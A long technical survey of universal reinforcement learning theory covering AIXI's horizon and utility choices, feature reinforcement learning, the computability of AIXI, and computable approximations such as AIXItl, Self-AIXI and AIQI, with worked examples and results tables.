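A far-sighted agent needs accurate forecasts of many steps at once, while Solomonoff's bound concerns only the next symbol. For a fixed number of steps $h$, a simple counting argument extends the bound. The extra surprise on the next $h$ symbols is the sum of the extra surprise on each, and adding up over all starting points counts every symbol at most $h$ times. The total expected extra surprise is therefore at most

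$$h\,\big(K(\mu)+O(1)\big)$$

For a source of 100 bits and a horizon of 459 steps, ignoring the constant, this is 45,900 bits instead of 100.

If the horizon grows with age, the argument counts errors on later symbols more times. Solomonoff's bound does not limit how late errors may come, so the total counted this way may be infinite. Hutter nevertheless reports that $M$'s forecasts converge to the true probabilities however fast the horizon grows. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* attributes convergence for an infinite horizon to a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which does not give a rate.

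This convergence can be very slow, as the black ravens show. Forecasting the whole future of an endless run of black ravens means forecasting that no exception will ever appear, and the probability $M$ assigns to an exception falls extremely slowly. Hutter expected convergence to be reasonably fast for horizons that grow slowly, and listed proving this among his open problems. For AIXI, such a proof would help only with forecasts of what follows from its own policy.

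### Utilities that are not sums of rewards

Wyeth and Hutter replace the discounted sum of rewards with a utility function $u$ that scores whole histories, so environments need to produce only observations, not rewards. For example, the utility could be $2^{-t}$ if the agent first sees a finished bridge at step $t$, and 0 if it never sees one.

To guarantee that an optimal policy exists, they require $u$ to be continuous. This means that, as the agent sees more of any infinite history $\omega$, the best and worst utilities still possible approach the same number:

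$$u(\omega)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_{\omega'\text{ extends }\omega_{1:n}}u(\omega')=\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_{\omega'\text{ extends }\omega_{1:n}}u(\omega')$$

Discounted reward meets this condition because the weight remaining after step $n$ tends to zero. The undiscounted button problem fails it because, after any amount of waiting, the agent could still get almost 1 or nothing. No policy is optimal in that problem, since pressing one step later is always better. The condition also excludes a utility function that equals 1 if some disaster never happens and 0 if it does, since the disaster always remains possible.

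Continuity generalizes the effective horizon. With finitely many possible actions and percepts, it implies that for every $\varepsilon$ there is a step after which nothing can change the utility by more than $\varepsilon$. Wyeth and Hutter's agents can pursue many more goals than AIXI can, but the distant future still has less and less effect on their utility. Wyeth and Hutter plan to study a larger class of utilities.

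### What happens when the predictions stop?

With a general utility function, we have to choose whether to interpret $M$'s missing probability as a chance of death or as ignorance. If it is a chance of death, the utility function must also score finite histories. The usual definition of value scores them by the rewards received before death, which is equivalent to giving zero reward afterward.

This makes the agent's attitude to death depend on where the range of rewards starts. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes no difference to an agent that is sure to live forever. But if rewards ran from 0 to 1, they now run from −1 to 0, and death changes from the worst possible future to the best. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter studied the resulting suicidal behaviour in a 2016 paper.

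If we interpret the missing probability as ignorance, the agent considers every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In the toy case from the first section, $M$ gave 128/145 to a 0 and 1/145 to a 1, and left 16/145 unassigned. The true chance of a 0 could therefore be anything from 128/145 to 144/145.

The Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s, turns such a set into a single value. For a utility that is never negative and a semimeasure $\nu$, it is

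$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db$$

If a history breaks off, $\nu(u\ge b)$ includes its probability only if every possible continuation would give a utility of at least $b$. The result equals the lowest expected utility over all the distributions in the set, so an agent that maximises it plans for the worst case. In the toy case, a bet that pays 1 if the next bit is 0 is worth 128/145, and the opposite bet is worth 1/145.

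If the possible rewards include 0 and none is negative, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, and the Choquet integral gives the usual value of AIXI. Otherwise the two readings can recommend different actions. In the perilous environment described earlier, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance each time of ending everything before the reward arrives. The possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation is a reward of 1 forever.

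| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 |

Only the first row leads to the right actions if the environment really does end, but it makes the agent too cautious if the silence is a defect of the predictors.

Wyeth and Hutter leave the question open. They acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a well-founded way to normalise instead. The Choquet integral can make values easier to approximate from below, but it cannot represent every utility that the death reading allows, such as that of an agent that prefers dying to the worst life still available to it.

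### What remains free

*From AGI to ASI* still lists a time horizon or discounting scheme among AIXI's assumptions. Requiring consistency narrows the choice to fixed lists of weights but does not select one. Weights that fall as a power of $k$ avoid a fixed time scale, but someone has to choose the power, and the table of horizons shows how much this choice matters. With general utilities, someone has to choose the whole function $u$, as well as the scores for finite histories or a rule for dealing with ignorance.

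Legg and Hutter proposed removing the discount and having the environments limit the total reward. A world where early rewards matter more would give larger rewards at the start. How far ahead the agent looks would then depend on the weights of the environments, and so on the reference machine. Lattimore and Hutter find the approach elegant, but note that an explicit discount lets the designer adjust how short-sighted the agent is.

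Hutter ranked AIXI's dependence on its parameters last in importance among his 28 problems and expected it to be inessential. This now looks doubtful for the horizon, since the discount helps determine which guarantees any agent can achieve. The parameters also affect one another. Hutter argued that a designer can reduce any interface to single bits by splitting up complex observations. If each bit of a 1,000-bit image then takes one step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has a horizon of less than half an image.

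## Can an agent learn which parts of its history matter?

The agents described so far base each decision on their full history, which never recurs because it gets longer at every step. Most practical reinforcement learning methods assume a Markov decision process, where the past matters only through the current state, and learn by averaging what followed each action on earlier visits to that state. If every history counts as a separate state, the agent has no earlier visits to average.

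Designers usually choose by hand which parts of the history an agent uses. A chess program can ignore how a position arose and look only at the board, and a program that tracks moving objects can keep their last two positions, which also give their speeds. Hutter (2009) set out to automate this choice in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*. A feature map $\Phi$ compresses the history $h_t$ into a state $s_t=\Phi(h_t)$. The map must keep enough of the history for the agent to predict its rewards, but if it keeps everything, no state recurs and the agent cannot learn.

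### The cost of a map

To score a map, Hutter applies it to the history so far and counts the bits needed to record the resulting states and rewards:

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\Phi\mid h_n):=\mathrm{CL}(s_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})+\mathrm{CL}(r_{1:n}\mid s_{1:n},a_{1:n})+\mathrm{CL}(\Phi)$$

The three terms are the code lengths (CL) of the states given the actions, of the rewards given the states and actions, and of the map itself. Too few states make the rewards look random, which lengthens their code, while too many lengthen the code for the states. Observations do not appear in the formula, so a map can discard a screen of patternless images without penalty.

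To calculate the first two terms, Hutter sorts the steps into groups. For the states, each group contains the steps that start from the same state with the same action. For the rewards, the steps in a group must also lead to the same next state. If the states really form a Markov decision process, the outcomes within a group are independent draws. Recording $n$ draws from $m$ possible outcomes takes about

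$$nH+\frac{m-1}{2}\log_2 n$$

bits, where $H$ is the entropy per draw at the observed frequencies. The second part pays for writing down the frequencies themselves. Each takes only $\frac12\log_2 n$ bits, because $n$ draws determine a frequency only to within about $1/\sqrt n$.

Suppose that the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 for 1,000 steps, each reward equals the current observation, and the agent has only one action. A map that keeps none of the history has a single state, so recording the states takes no bits. Half the rewards are 0 and half are 1, so recording them takes 1,000 bits, plus about 5 for their frequency. A map that keeps the last observation has two states. Each state always leads to the other and has its own fixed reward, so $H$ is zero throughout. The only bits needed are 18 to record four frequencies, each from about 500 draws. The second map therefore has the lower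 total, 18 bits compared with 1,005.

A map that keeps the last two observations also visits only two states, 01 and 10, and its states and rewards also take 18 bits to encode. The term $\mathrm{CL}(\Phi)$ breaks the tie in favour of the simpler map. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (Hutter, 2008) gave an earlier version of the cost that lacked this term.

Hutter's own example has less regular data. The observations are fair coin flips, and the reward is twice the previous observation plus the current one, so it can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. His formulas give these costs for 1,000 steps, leaving out the description of the map:

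| Observations kept | States | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,279 |

The map that keeps two observations gives the shortest code, as it should. Keeping one observation gives a slightly longer code than keeping none. It saves 1,000 bits on the rewards, but the states are now random and take 1,000 bits to record, and there are more frequencies to write down.

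### Searching for a cheap map

Hutter's simplest search works on context trees, which map each history to a state made up of its most recent steps. The number of steps varies with the situation. The search repeatedly picks a state and either splits it, by looking one observation further back, or merges it with its neighbours. It always accepts a change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by $d$ bits, the search accepts it with probability $2^{-d}$.

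In the coin-flip example, such a search can get stuck. It must accept the map that keeps one observation before it can move from the map that keeps none to the map that keeps two. That step increases the code length by 21 bits, so each attempt has about a one in two million chance of succeeding. More data makes this worse, because the increase grows with the logarithm of the history's length.

*Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) uses parallel tempering to reduce this problem. This method runs several searches at once, some of which accept worse maps much more readily than others. The searches exchange maps, so the stricter ones can refine what the looser ones find. There are too many trees to try them all. With two actions and two observations, the paper's formula gives about $2\times10^{45}$ trees that look back over at most four actions and four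 observations.

### Does the cheapest map become the right one?

Even a perfect search would be useless if the best-scoring map were a bad one. Hutter and Sunehag (2010), in *Consistency of Feature Markov Processes*, proved that enough data removes this problem for at least a limited class of maps. They began with pure prediction and a finite list of maps. Each map is a finite-state machine, so the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Each also has bounded memory, so some fixed number of recent symbols determines the current state. If such a machine produces the data and can always get from any of its states to any other, then with probability one, the best-scoring map leads to the best available model from some time onward.

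The proof compares rates of growth. A map that leads to a worse model needs at least some fixed number of extra bits per step, so its total excess grows in proportion to the length of the data. The penalty for extra states grows more slowly, typically as a logarithm, so the excess eventually outweighs it.

Requiring bounded memory rules out a two-state machine that tracks whether the number of ones so far is even, because no fixed number of recent symbols determines this. For infinite lists of maps, the penalty for extra states must also grow fast enough to stop the search from choosing ever larger maps. Hutter and Sunehag conjectured that the Bayesian information criterion, a standard penalty from statistics, is sufficient, but did not prove it.

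For an agent that acts, they used a version of the cost that codes only the rewards, and they had to assume that the frequency of each action in each state converges. A learning agent may violate this assumption, because it changes its policy whenever it changes its map. Their theorem also gives no convergence rate and does not bound the reward lost before the agent finds a good map.

### Experiments from 2011 to 2013

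Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on four small tasks. Their agent took 5,000 random actions, searched for a context tree, and then used Q-learning to learn how to act in the resulting states. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state and updates the estimate after every step.

| Task | What the agent has to remember | States found |
|---|---|---|
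| 4×4 grid | Its recent moves, since it cannot see where it is | 34 |
| Tiger | Which door the noises came from | 39 |
| Cheese maze | How it reached its cell, since some cells look alike | 43 |
| Kuhn poker | Its card and the betting | 89 |

On all four tasks, the agent eventually performed about as well as an approximation of AIXI that averages over context trees, and it took minutes instead of hours. It also did better overall than two older methods that learn from histories, U-tree and active-LZ. For instance, active-LZ had not found the best policy on the grid after 50,000 steps.

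In the tiger task, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10 and opening the wrong one gives −100. Listening gives a reward of −1 and produces a noise that indicates the correct door 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door after listening once loses 7.5 per episode on average, so the agent has to remember more than one noise. The agent learned to listen twice, listen a third time if the first two noises disagreed, and then follow the majority. This earns about 0.33 per step. An agent that listened until the noises had indicated one door two more times than the other would earn about 1.08 per step, but the number of noises it might have to remember has no fixed limit.

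The random search could still miss a good tree, especially on larger tasks. *Context Tree Maximizing* (Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) replaced it with a method that calculates the best-scoring context tree exactly. On six tasks, including a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings, the new agent matched the AIXI approximation in about a tenth of the time. On Pac-Man, however, it needed 100 million steps, and it discarded its earlier data at the start of each round of learning to save memory.

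Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning*, changed the cost itself. An agent chooses its actions by their values, so they scored a map by how consistently it can estimate values:

$$\mathrm{Cost}_{QL}(\Phi)=\min_Q\ \frac12\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(r_{t+1}+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-Q(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\,|S||A|\log_2 n$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the highest of these estimates in state $s$. The bracket is the difference between the estimate and the value implied by one step of experience, and the last term adds a penalty for each state–action pair. A map no longer gets a lower cost for predicting its own states.

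The same idea works when the agent calculates values from a list of features, such as "there was a wall to the left two steps ago", instead of storing one for every state. In the cheese maze, this reduced the number of stored values from 64 to 36. On Pac-Man, Daswani and colleagues compared their agent with the AIXI approximation:

| Agent | Processor cores | Memory | Time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
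| AIXI approximation, last 4 observations | 8 | 32 GB | 60 hours | 100,000 |
| AIXI approximation, last 2 observations | 8 | 14.5 GB | 49.5 hours | 350,000 |
| Feature agent, last 4 observations | 1 | 0.4 GB | 17.5 hours | 350,000 |

The feature agent collected about as much reward as the AIXI approximation that used two observations. The comparison is based on a single run, and the AIXI approximation that used four observations ran out of memory after 100,000 steps. Daswani and colleagues noted that a consistency theorem like Hutter and Sunehag's would hold for their cost function, but they could not guarantee that its conditions were met because their agent keeps changing its policy.

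### States that are not Markov

A state can contain enough information to choose the best action but not enough to predict the next state. Suppose a light shows red or green, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for pressing the button of the same colour and 0 otherwise. The colours repeat the pattern red, red, green, green. The agent only needs the current colour to act perfectly, but Hutter's original cost function is lower for a map that also keeps the previous colour, because the next colour is then certain and takes almost no bits to encode. If the colours followed a rule that depended on the whole history, there might be no map to a finite set of states that makes them Markov, but the current colour would still be enough to act perfectly.

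In 2014 Hutter proved a general result of this kind, which he called extreme state aggregation. Let $Q^*(h,a)$ be the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ after history $h$ and acting optimally from then on. Group the histories so that, within each group, $Q^*$ varies by at most $\delta$ for every action. Now treat the groups as the states of an ordinary Markov decision process, with transition probabilities and rewards averaged over the histories in each group. This process may predict the real environment badly, but with a discount factor of $\gamma$, its best policy loses at most

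$$\frac{2\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in the real environment. Grouping changes the estimated values by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Acting on these estimates can lose up to twice that at each step, and adding up the discounted losses contributes another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

This also limits how many states an agent needs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Cut this range into intervals of width $\delta$, and put two histories in the same group if their values fall in the same interval for every action. To keep the total loss below $\varepsilon$, it is enough to have

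$$|S|\ \le\ \left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|A|}$$

states, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The bound is the same for every environment, however complicated. However, it is large. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a loss of at most 0.1, out of a possible total of 10, it allows 900 million states for two actions and about $6\times10^{44}$ for ten.

Sultan Majeed and Hutter reduced the dependence on the number of actions in 2021. Their agent chooses each action through a series of yes-or-no decisions, so that 1,024 actions become ten decisions in a row. The agent then has only two options at a time, but has to plan over ten times as many steps. The bound becomes proportional to

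$$\frac{(\log_2|A|)^6}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6}$$

In the same example with 1,024 actions, this reduces the bound from about $10^{4585}$ states to about $10^{14}$, ignoring constant factors.

Majeed and Hutter had already shown in 2018 that ordinary Q-learning can work on states like these. The usual convergence proof assumes a Markov decision process, but they proved that Q-learning also converges to the optimal values whenever all histories that share a state have the same optimal values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and makes smaller and smaller adjustments. Each step moves an estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. Once the estimates are correct, these adjustments average out to zero after every history in the group, so it does not matter how often each history occurs. The condition is also necessary because a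 state whose histories have different optimal values has no single correct value to learn. In the example with the coloured light, Q-learning would therefore succeed with the current colour as its state, whatever rule the colours follow.

### From feature maps to learned agent states

*Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2014) surveyed the first five years of this research and named Atari video games as the next big challenge. By then the method had solved many toy problems, including some that need long memories. But context trees could not cope when there were many possible observations, and the cost function based on predicting states could lead to maps much larger than necessary. Hutter had also suggested describing a state by many separate features and learning which ones influence each other. In general, finding the best such structure is NP-complete, and the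 agent would have to repeat the search for every map it considered.

The research slowed after that, probably because neural networks overtook it. In 2013, researchers at DeepMind had combined Q-learning with a neural network that learned to play several Atari games from the screen. The researchers chose by hand how much history to keep, using the last four frames as input, and the network learned which features of those frames mattered.

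Later researchers studied memory under the name "agent state", a summary that the agent updates at each step from the old summary, its last action and the new observation. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier approaches. Shi Dong and colleagues fixed the update rule in advance and learned only how to act on the summary. Jayakumar Subramanian and colleagues trained the summary to predict rewards and future observations. Kar and colleagues instead train the update rule and the policy together to increase reward, for much the same reason that Daswani and colleagues changed Hutter's cost.

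They treat updating the memory as a kind of action. At each step the agent draws a new memory state $S_t$ and an action $A_t$ from a rule with adjustable parameters $\theta$. For an episode of $H$ steps, the expected total reward $J(\theta)$ changes with the parameters according to

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}G_t\,\nabla\log p_t(\theta)\Big]$$

where $G_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ to the end, and $p_t(\theta)$ is the probability of drawing $S_t$ and $A_t$ given the previous memory state, the previous action and the new observation. After a good episode, the method makes both the actions and the memory updates that led to it more likely. The formula holds even if observations and rewards depend on the entire history.

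Kar and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, including the cheese maze and balancing a pole on a cart when the agent observes only their speeds. They trained each agent for a million steps, with ten random seeds. When they compared the best agent from each run, their method had a higher median score than two versions of Subramanian's approach on every task, although its progress was sometimes erratic. They chose the number of memory states in advance for each task, whereas Hutter intended his cost function to determine that number automatically.

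The method provably approaches a stationary point, where no small change to the parameters would improve the expected reward to first order, but the policy at that point can be poor. Suppose that a sign at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the far end, and that the agent's memory ignores the sign and its policy ignores the memory. Changing only the memory would not help, because the policy would still ignore it, and changing only the policy would not help, because the memory contains nothing useful. An agent that turns left or right at random is then at a stationary point and gets the reward only half the time. Random variation may move it away, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Kar and colleagues leave the conditions for reaching the best policy as an open problem. The guarantee also weakens quickly as episodes get longer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the agent needs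 128 times as many episodes for the same bound when the episode length doubles.

### Finding a good map efficiently

Extreme state aggregation proves that a finite map exists for every environment, but it groups histories by their optimal values, which the agent would know only if it had already solved the problem. Consistency theorems show that the best-scoring map on a list is eventually a good one, but not how to find it. For context trees, an algorithm can calculate the best-scoring tree directly, but many useful maps are not small context trees. None of these results bounds the total experience and computing time that an agent needs to find a nearly optimal map in a rich class.

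One obstacle is that a useful feature may show no benefit until the agent has found others. Suppose the observations are coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if five particular observations among the last 100 include an odd number of ones. Even four of the five give no information about the reward, so a search that adds one feature at a time has no guidance among the roughly 75 million possible sets of five. Algebra gives a shortcut in this example, but a general search cannot rely on such shortcuts.

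The agent's own behaviour is another obstacle. Suppose a map merges two rooms that look alike, and pulling a lever gives a reward of 1 in one room and −3 in the other. With the rooms merged, the lever seems to give −1 on average, so the agent stops pulling it. Telling the rooms apart would save a fixed number of bits on the few early pulls, but the penalty for an extra state keeps growing with the length of the history. The merged map can therefore end up with the lower cost permanently, even though an agent that could tell the rooms apart would earn more. Any proof that an agent finds good maps efficiently would have to cover how it explores as well as how it searches for maps.

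## How close can a computable agent come to AIXI?

Feature maps make an agent practical by discarding most of its history. Some researchers instead keep the whole history and study how much of AIXI's behaviour a program can reproduce. No program can reproduce all of it, but some versions of AIXI are much further from being computable than others.

### Levels of uncomputability

A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that reports whether any given program will eventually stop. A computer with such an oracle could calculate exactly what is limit-computable. A second, stronger oracle would answer the same question about programs that use the first, and so on. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter worked out how many levels of oracle are enough for various agents. They argued that an ideal agent should need at most one level, because ordinary programs cannot even approximate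 anything that requires more.

| Agent | Levels for the best action | Levels for an action within $\varepsilon$ of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never ends | 1 | 0 |
| AIXI, usual definition of value | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI, original definition, fixed lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI, original definition, discounting | 3 | 2 |

Exact optimality always requires one more level than near-optimality, because actions can tie. The last row needs another level because Hutter's original definition of value for an infinite horizon ignores the rewards in any history that eventually ends. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and then 0 forever. Under the original definition, the second action has the higher value. The usual definition counts every reward the agent receives, so the first action has the higher value. The usual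 definition also makes near-optimal AIXI limit-computable, even if the tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero over time at any computable rate. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter also modified BayesExp, an agent that explores in bursts, to make it limit-computable while keeping it weakly asymptotically optimal.

Exact AIXI is uncomputable on every reference machine. If its policy were computable, there would be a computable world that gives a reward of 0 while the agent follows that policy and 1 forever after its first departure. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, so its expected reward for following the policy in this world would fall towards zero. But the world assigns probability 1 to its own history, so its weight in the mixture never drops below its initial value, and the expected reward for departing is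 always at least that value. Departing would eventually have the higher expected reward, so AIXI would depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

The known result for near-optimal versions is narrower. Leike and Hutter built a reference machine on which any policy within 1/9 of optimal would solve the halting problem. In the environment this machine weights most heavily, the agent receives a number $n$ and chooses between two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2 from then on, and the other gives a reward of 1 if the $n$th program halts; otherwise, the environment ends.

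For AIXI with the original definition and discounting, three levels are enough, but the proof that covers every machine shows only that at least one is needed. Wyeth wants to know exactly where AIXI and its near-optimal versions lie, and has found a mismatch in the definitions behind the classification. A program that approximates a quantity from above can eventually confirm that the quantity is below a given number, but may never confirm that the two are equal. Leike's definition of the corresponding class requires the program to be able to confirm both. Wyeth considers the mismatch minor, but has been correcting the results that depend on it, including some in the 2024 textbook.

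### AIXItl and the search for proofs

In the same year that he introduced AIXI, Hutter described a computable version, AIXItl, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Its candidate policies are programs of at most $l$ bits. Each program reads the history and, within $t$ steps, outputs an action and an estimate of its own future reward.

A worthless candidate could print the highest possible estimate every time. So before it starts to act, AIXItl searches through all proofs up to a fixed length, and keeps only the candidates for which it finds a proof that their estimates never exceed their true value under AIXI's mixture. At each step it runs all the survivors and takes the action that comes with the highest estimate. There are about $2^l$ candidates, so a step takes time of order

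$$t\cdot 2^l$$

If $l=100$, about the length of a twelve-letter word, and each candidate runs for a billion steps, a machine that performs $10^{18}$ operations a second would need about 40 trillion years to choose one action.

AIXItl is the best of its class in the sense that its estimate is always at least as high as that of any candidate that passes the test. This compares provable estimates, not rewards. AIXItl would never follow a program that plays superb chess if no short proof showed how good the program was, or if the program's estimates were far too low. The comparison is also uneven, because AIXItl uses about $2^l$ times as much computation as each candidate. Hutter's later search method for well-defined problems also relies on proofs but avoids this multiplicative factor.

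*Goedel Machines* describes AIXItl as asymptotically optimal, meaning it approaches AIXI as the limits are relaxed. Wyeth and Hutter note that this depends on the strength of the proof system, and that it can be shown when a program can approximate AIXI's values from below. This is possible if rewards are never negative. A candidate program can then spend its $t$ steps running possible worlds and adding up the weighted rewards found so far. The total can only rise, so it is easy to prove that it does not exceed the true value. With negative rewards the total can also fall, and the argument fails. Approximation from below does not make AIXI itself any more computable, since choosing an action still requires comparing two such estimates.

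### Penalising slow programs

A different approach is to change the prior. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. In one simple version, a program of $\ell$ bits that needs $T$ steps to print the data has weight $2^{-\ell}/T$. To calculate the total weight to within 0.001, one can ignore every program that takes more than 1,000 steps, because together those programs weigh less than 0.001. This makes the prior computable, and *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* presents it as a way to scale the universal approach down until a computer can carry it out. Computing the prior is still very slow. A patternless string of $n$ bits has a weight of around $2^{-n}$ or less, so a useful estimate requires running programs for roughly $2^n$ steps.

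The cost in generality follows from the dominance argument behind Solomonoff's bound. If an $\ell$-bit program prints the first $n$ symbols in $T(n)$ steps, the total surprise on those symbols is at most

$$\ell+\log_2 T(n)$$

For a 100-bit program that takes $n^2$ steps, the bound is 140 bits after a million symbols. It keeps growing, unlike Solomonoff's, but slowly enough that the average surprise per symbol tends to zero. If the program takes $2^n$ steps, the bound is $100+n$ bits, which is worse than guessing at random.

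The speed prior assumes that the data are quick to compute as well as computable. Putnam's argument shows that any computable predictor needs some assumption of this kind. The sequence that defeats the speed prior is computable but slow to produce, because producing it requires running the predictor itself.

### MC-AIXI-CTW and its descendants

In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues showed that a scaled-down AIXI could learn simple games. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, served as a benchmark for the feature agents. It replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over context trees of limited depth. An algorithm called context tree weighting computes the whole mixture in time proportional to the depth. The agent also replaces exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures, mostly the promising ones.

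*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes these as the only non-trivial experiments on AIXI before its own. It also shows how quickly even a modest set of hypotheses becomes too large to list. A $6\times6$ grid in which every cell is either empty or a wall has $2^{36}$ possible layouts, about 70 billion. One of the paper's models therefore gives the agent the layout and leaves only the reward's location uncertain, which reduces the number of hypotheses to 36. Another treats each cell separately. Samuel Yang-Zhao and colleagues have since built approximations that use logical descriptions of the state. These agents can do well in the worlds they were designed for, but none of AIXI's guarantees apply to them in other worlds.

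### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI plans from scratch at every step and keeps nothing from the effort. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), proposed an agent that learns from its own decisions instead. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has the usual mixture of environments $\xi$ and a second mixture, $\zeta$, of policies it might be following. It treats its own past actions as data and updates $\zeta$ by Bayes' rule. It then chooses

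$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ now and afterwards behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. The agent improves only its next action. But $\zeta$ then learns to predict the improved action, so the next choice starts from a better forecast of how the agent will behave.

Catt and colleagues proved that the value of Self-AIXI's policy converges to AIXI's in expectation under two assumptions. The first is that $\zeta$ includes Self-AIXI's own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) stresses that this is crucial, because without it the self-predictions may not become accurate. The second is that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which means roughly that its shortfall after actions it does not take is not much larger, on average, than its shortfall on the path it follows.

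An example shows why Catt and colleagues needed the second assumption. An agent repeatedly reaches a fork where the left path gives 0.6. The right path leads to a second fork, where one branch gives 1 and the other 0. The agent has never been to the second fork, and $\zeta$ predicts that it would choose at random there. So Self-AIXI values the right path at 0.5 and always goes left. It would pick the better branch at the second fork, but it never gets there, so the prediction is never corrected. If AIXI knew the same rewards, it would plan through both forks and go right. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the assumption holds except in exotic cases, but did not prove it.

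They also tested the idea by modifying MC-AIXI-CTW, which assumes random actions when it simulates the future. The modified agent instead uses a learned prediction of its own actions. The table gives the average reward per step at the end of a single run of 10,000 steps on each task.

| Task | Random simulated actions | Self-predicted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
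| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Self-prediction clearly helped on the first three tasks and made little difference on the other two. Because both agents used tree search, the experiment shows that self-prediction can improve planning but does not show that it can replace planning.

### AIQI: predicting returns directly

Self-AIXI still needs a model of its environment. AIQI, the agent that Kim and Lee introduced in February 2026, does without one. It was the first model-free agent with a proof of near-optimality in general environments. Before each step, it predicts the discounted reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps, for each action it could take:

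$$\hat Q(h,a)=\sum_z z\,\psi(z\mid h,a)$$

Here $z$ is the return, rounded down to a multiple of $1/M$, and $\psi$ is a Bayes mixture of return predictors. AIQI takes the action with the highest $\hat Q$, but with a small fixed probability $\tau$ it acts at random instead. It does not simulate what the world might do next.

One difficulty is that each return is known only after a delay. At step 9 with $H=4$, the agent does not yet know the return from step 8, because it depends on rewards up to step 11. Kim and Lee therefore use $N \ge H$ separate predictors in rotation. With $N=4$, the predictor for step 9 uses the returns from steps 1 and 5, which are both complete by then.

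The main theorem is that, for any $\varepsilon>0$, AIQI can be configured so that, in every environment in the class, its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable in the long run, with probability one. The discount must be geometric or fall faster, which keeps the horizon bounded. The theorem also assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the mixture $\psi$ must include the true distribution of AIQI's own returns, which depends on $\psi$ itself.

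The proof compares two shortfalls. Let $\delta(h)$ be the gap between the agent's value and the best attainable, and $\delta_1(h)$ the part it could gain by improving only its next action. Then

$$\delta(h)\ \le\ \gamma\,\mathbf{E}[\delta(h')]+\delta_1(h)$$

where $h'$ is the history one step later, after the action for which the agent's value falls furthest below the optimal one. Applying this $L$ times leaves a remainder of at most $\gamma^L$ and a sum of one-step gaps. The one-step gaps become small wherever AIQI predicts its returns accurately, but some of them belong to histories that the agent might never visit. This is where Self-AIXI needed its extra assumption. AIQI's random actions make the assumption unnecessary, because they give every sequence of $L$ actions a probability of at least $(\tau/|A|)^L$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Once the forecasts are accurate enough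 on the histories the agent does produce, they must be accurate on these others too.

Kim and Lee showed that the same random exploration fixes the proof for Self-AIXI. In the example with two forks, the agent sometimes turns right by chance, sees itself pick the better branch, and learns that the right-hand path has a value of nearly 1.

For $\varepsilon=0.1$, a discount factor of 0.9 and two actions, the theorem uses an exploration rate of 0.001, a return over 66 steps and 104 predictors. The forecasts are then "accurate enough" for the proof only when they are within about $10^{-129}$ of the truth. The agent may do well much sooner, but the theorem does not bound how long this takes.

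Constant exploration is also dangerous. If an agent always has one safe action and one fatal one, an exploration rate of 0.001 leads it to take the fatal action after about 2,000 steps on average. Like other asymptotic guarantees, the theorem does not rule this out.

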